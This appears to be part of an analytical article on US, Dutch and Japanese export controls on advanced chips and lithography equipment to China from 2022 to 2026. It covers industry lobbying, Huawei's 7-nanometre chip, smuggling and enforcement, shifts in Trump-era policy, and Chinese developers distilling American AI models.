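Washington also wanted to keep lithography machines, which project a chip's pattern onto silicon, from China. It could not do this alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 99% of the main types in 2019. That year, the Dutch government had stopped licensing exports to China of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese chipmakers could still buy the next best kind, immersion machines.

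In January 2023, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan hosted Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House. By the end of the month, both countries had agreed to join the US export controls. The governments did not publish the terms, and some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding". Sources confirmed to CSIS that it restricted exports of advanced lithography machines and kept Dutch and Japanese companies from supplying replacements for the American tools. CSIS inferred from the thresholds in the US rule and earlier official recommendations that the restrictions covered immersion lithography machines. Hayashi's part in the Journal's coverage of the agreement is unconfirmed.

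After the agreement, the three countries' rules still differed on which Chinese companies and tools to restrict and whether their citizens could service machines in China, and the American rules were stricter on each point. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan had its own concern about military AI, but that its government had decided "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States." In late 2024, both allies were still resisting pressure to go further, the Taipei Times reported.

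### The companies' case

On July 17, 2023, the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia met Secretary of State Antony Blinken to argue against more limits on chip sales to China. They also met other officials, including Raimondo, Sullivan and Lael Brainard, the director of the National Economic Council, according to Xie (2023), in *US Tech Leaders Aim for Fewer Export Curbs on AI Chips*. Whether Hayashi covered the lobbying for the Journal is unconfirmed.

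John Neuffer, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had said beforehand that China was the largest market for chips and that American companies "simply need to do business there" to keep growing and innovating. The argument depends on chip companies using sales to pay for research. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so each lost sale takes away money that could have gone towards the next design, and a foreign rival that makes the sale instead gets that money.

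Nvidia's results since then do not show the predicted damage to research budgets. According to The Wire China, its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024 while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%, which implies that the total grew to between four and five times its 2022 level. Nvidia would presumably have earned more without the controls, but demand elsewhere left it with far more money for research than before. A company in an allied country could not easily take its place either, because the US rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology.

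The argument about foreign rivals was stronger for the toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, which had Dutch and Japanese competitors ready to sell to some of the same customers. Officials largely accepted this argument, but instead of relaxing the controls, they asked allies to match them. Estevez called acting first "a down payment" that showed Washington had "skin in the game". Raimondo later said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". Sullivan rejected weighing the controls against sales, and had said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

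The companies had some sympathy inside the government. Before the October 2023 rule, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the White House and the other three agencies involved refused. A former senior Commerce official thought Nvidia had hurt its own cause because it "wanted no line to be drawn", when it might have had more success arguing about where to draw it.

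The toolmakers did argue about where to draw the line, and had more success. In 2024 they objected to American sanctions on important Chinese customers that the allies had not agreed to match. A draft late that year left several of Huawei's suppliers, including the memory maker ChangXin, off the Entity List, according to the Taipei Times. Most of the more than 100 planned additions were Chinese toolmakers, which compete with the American companies rather than buy from them. One person familiar with the toolmakers' talks with officials said their cooperative approach had let them keep doing "a ton of business in China", and that allowing this may have been a mistake.

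In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the company's case directly to President Trump. That August the administration reversed its ban on selling the H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

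## Whether isolating China proved harder than expected

In her June 12, 2023, story on the allied factories, Hayashi also made the broader claim that cutting China off from advanced technology was proving harder than expected. Whether she was right depends partly on what people had expected. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article comparing the chip controls with the West's Cold War restrictions, describes a lot of early optimism. Sullivan called export controls "a new strategic asset" that could eventually weaken adversaries on the battlefield, and commentators called Biden's rules "a painful blow".

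The answer also depends on whether the controls were meant to slow China or stop it. To slow China, they only need to make its chips arrive later, cost more or come in smaller numbers than they otherwise would. Stopping China is much harder, because the chips must never arrive.

Brief searches found no Journal story under Hayashi's byline on Huawei, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo or enforcement, and no signed commentary by her on chip controls since she left the paper.

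### Can China make advanced chips?

On August 29, 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of logic chips, made the phone's main processor, a 7-nanometre chip of the same generation as Nvidia's A100.

Washington had hoped to hold China well short of this point. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the Biden administration wanted the October 2022 rule to push Chinese manufacturing back to before the 14-nanometre generation by forcing companies to close or convert their advanced production lines. Instead, SMIC moved forward. The policy had more effect on memory chips, where YMTC had to abandon a planned 232-layer product, at least temporarily.

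SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but older machines can also make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC had used them to do so by 2018. US rules had also let SMIC buy most of the other equipment. From December 2020, SMIC's Entity List terms set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Few tools fit that description, because a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment from one generation to the next. Suppliers made this point in their licence applications, which BIS often approved. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC worth nearly $42 billion, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites.

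By July 2022, SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for mining cryptocurrency, and it had been working on the process for the phone chip since at least early 2020. The phone is therefore strong evidence that the Entity List terms failed, but weaker evidence against the October 2022 rule, which came after SMIC had bought much of what it needed. The phone also did not show that China could do without foreign equipment. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre plant uses.

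Raimondo's public view of the phone changed over the next few months. In September 2023 she saw no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale (The Standard, *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*). On October 4 she told a Senate hearing that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" (Lim (2023), *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*). By April 2024 she was citing the phone as evidence that the controls worked, because the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States" (Hawkins and Diaz (2024), *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). The October and April remarks are compatible because the chip was a few generations behind the best from TSMC and Samsung, but generations ahead of where Washington had wanted China to stop.

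Figures from Federal Reserve staff support the "years behind" part. In their note *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*, Caines, Jeon and Quijano (2025) found that China had essentially no capacity to make the most advanced chips, at 5 nanometres or below. It had 17.6% of the world's capacity for chips between 6 and 27 nanometres, the group that includes Huawei's processor, and 30.2% for older ones. The Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking, Accessible Data* dates SMIC's arrival at 7 nanometres to February 2022, almost four years after TSMC's. The capacity figures are from the third quarter of 2023, however, and the note adds that SMIC had since announced that it could make 5-nanometre chips.

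Being able to make a chip also does not mean being able to make it cheaply. Kirk Yang, a technology analyst, told Lim that Chinese companies using older equipment were probably losing money on every chip and could take two or three times as long to make each one. Subsidies can cover the losses on a phone processor, but filling data centres with AI chips is harder because the chips are much larger and developers need huge numbers of them.

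China also had time to prepare for the allied limits on chipmaking tools. Its imports of Dutch tools rose nearly sevenfold between January 2023, when the Dutch restrictions were announced, and that October, when they were enforced, according to Caines and colleagues. China's total spending on chipmaking equipment rose from $22.4 billion in 2022 to $35.5 billion in 2023. A stockpile delays the effect of a ban, though the machines still need parts and servicing. Caines and colleagues note that most experts think China cannot copy extreme ultraviolet machines in the short to medium term, so it could fall further behind as other chipmakers advance.

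An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Without enough of it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The earlier rules focused on processors, so Chinese companies could still buy this memory in "massive volumes", according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory to the whole of China for the first time. The main targets were Chinese AI chip designers such as Huawei, which designs the Ascend series. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the new control covered every type then in production. The limit was sensible but came more than two years after the limit on the processors that use the memory.

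Some critics think the controls will eventually prove self-defeating. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American AI chips pushes it to develop its own. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds a "mixed picture", in which the controls have limited China's access to essential equipment, but China has increased its investment and taken market share from US companies. But China was already trying to develop its own chips before the 2022 rule. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a national security priority after 2018, when US controls hit the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The 2022 rule probably did make Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic tools.

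### Can BIS enforce the rules?

At the October 2023 hearing, Raimondo said that her department needed "different tools" to enforce the controls. Two months later she asked for more money, telling a defence conference in California that BIS had a budget of $200 million, "like the cost of a few fighter jets" (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). Her department had fined one company, the hard-drive maker Seagate, $300 million for violating the controls on sales to Huawei.

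Raimondo also warned companies against redesigning chips to fit just under a limit. If the new chip could still do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In practice, controls took much longer. BIS had taken a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800, and Nvidia had responded with three more China-specific chips, including the H20. The US government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, 16 months after the speech. A bigger budget would probably not have prevented the delay, since officials knew about the chip and had to decide whether to restrict it.

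Some of the gaps were in the rules themselves. The December 2024 package extended US authority over foreign-made tools going to certain Chinese plants but left out many others. Gregory Allen, the former Pentagon official, asked in Stars and Stripes (2024) why Washington would go to "these incredible lengths" and then exempt those plants. Two US officials told the newspaper that American toolmakers had lobbied for looser limits on Huawei's plants. They said Commerce was receptive, but the White House and three other departments blocked the change. A third official said lobbying had played no part in the decision. On December 4, two days after the rules came out, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained to BIS that its controls were helping some Chinese companies.

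Money matters more for catching smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department accused a network of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, including H200s, one of the company's more powerful models. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that prosecutors alleged the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand name. The authorities had detained two Chinese nationals, and the owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips, about a third of the number that Tencent arranged to rent legally in Japan that month. But one case is a poor guide to the total number smuggled, because prosecutors can only count the chips they find out about.

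On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The admission carries some weight because Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying the problem. It confirms that smuggling happens but does not show its scale.

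Huang attributed the difficulty to a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The computers may change hands again before they reach a data centre, and each sale is a chance to hide the real buyer. Lithography machines are much easier to control. Caines and colleagues point out that manufacturers sell so few of the most advanced ones that tracking their users is relatively easy.

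Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and also criticized the government, asking "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, is due to appear before the committee on December 17.

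Congress has been considering a more technical remedy, the Chip Security Act. It would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*. Such checks would address a weakness of licensing, which depends heavily on what an exporter knows at the time of sale.

### Will Washington hold the line?

Enforcement also depends on a government that wants to keep the restrictions. Since January 2025, US policy on AI chips has changed direction twice, loosening from May 2025 and tightening again in November 2026:

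| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | It decides to allow H200 sales, for a 25% fee | Looser |
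| January 2026 | BIS moves to case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited sales of AI chips to every foreign country except 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). Covering most of the world would have made it harder to get chips to China through a third country, but it would also have restricted many buyers with no connection to China. ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the controls, welcomed greater exports but said the Trump administration had not developed a "clear and consistent policy" to replace the rule.

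The H20 decisions are harder to explain on security grounds. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the limits, as CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* notes, so one could argue either that it was harmless or that the limits were too high. The government took the second view in April 2025 and had abandoned it by August. A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reports that security, economic and legal experts reacted to the deal with disbelief. According to the Congressional Research Service, the deal may face legal obstacles because the Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports and a federal statute prohibits BIS from charging fees for export licences.

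Allowing the H200 was a much bigger step than allowing the H20. By Nvidia's published performance figures, the H20 has a processing score of about 2,400, half the 4,800 at which a chip needs a licence. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times that limit. The decision came the same month prosecutors announced their case over smuggled H200s.

ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that these sales take money away from Chinese chip designers, pay for American research and keep Chinese AI companies dependent on US technology. It objects to the 25% fee because it works against those aims. Warren argued that the sales risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance". An opinion article in The Free Press (2025) points out that the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had called bans on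 advanced chips the company's biggest challenge.

Much of this depends on how soon China can make good AI chips in large numbers. If that will take many years, each H200 sold now relieves a real shortage, but if it will happen soon regardless, the controls mainly cost American companies sales. The evidence on manufacturing favours the first view, at least for the most advanced chips, so loosening the controls in 2025 seems to have seriously weakened them. It also means that China's access to American chips improved that year largely because Washington chose to allow it. Hayashi's 2023 story attributed the difficulty of isolating China to how closely the industry's companies and countries depend on one another, which explains the exemptions for Samsung and TSMC better than it explains the H200 sales.

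### Chinese AI in late 2026

Chinese AI models have narrowed the gap with American ones despite the controls. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a powerful model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

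In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a smaller OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers needed chips for the training, but OpenAI had already done the expensive work of producing good answers. Limits on chip exports don't prevent this, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

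Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese developers have an interest in playing down distillation, while Washington has an interest in emphasizing it, since that implies the chip controls would have worked better if Chinese companies had not copied American models.

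Both explanations are consistent with the controls slowing China without stopping it. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query many times, so its popularity is some evidence that the shortage is real. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.
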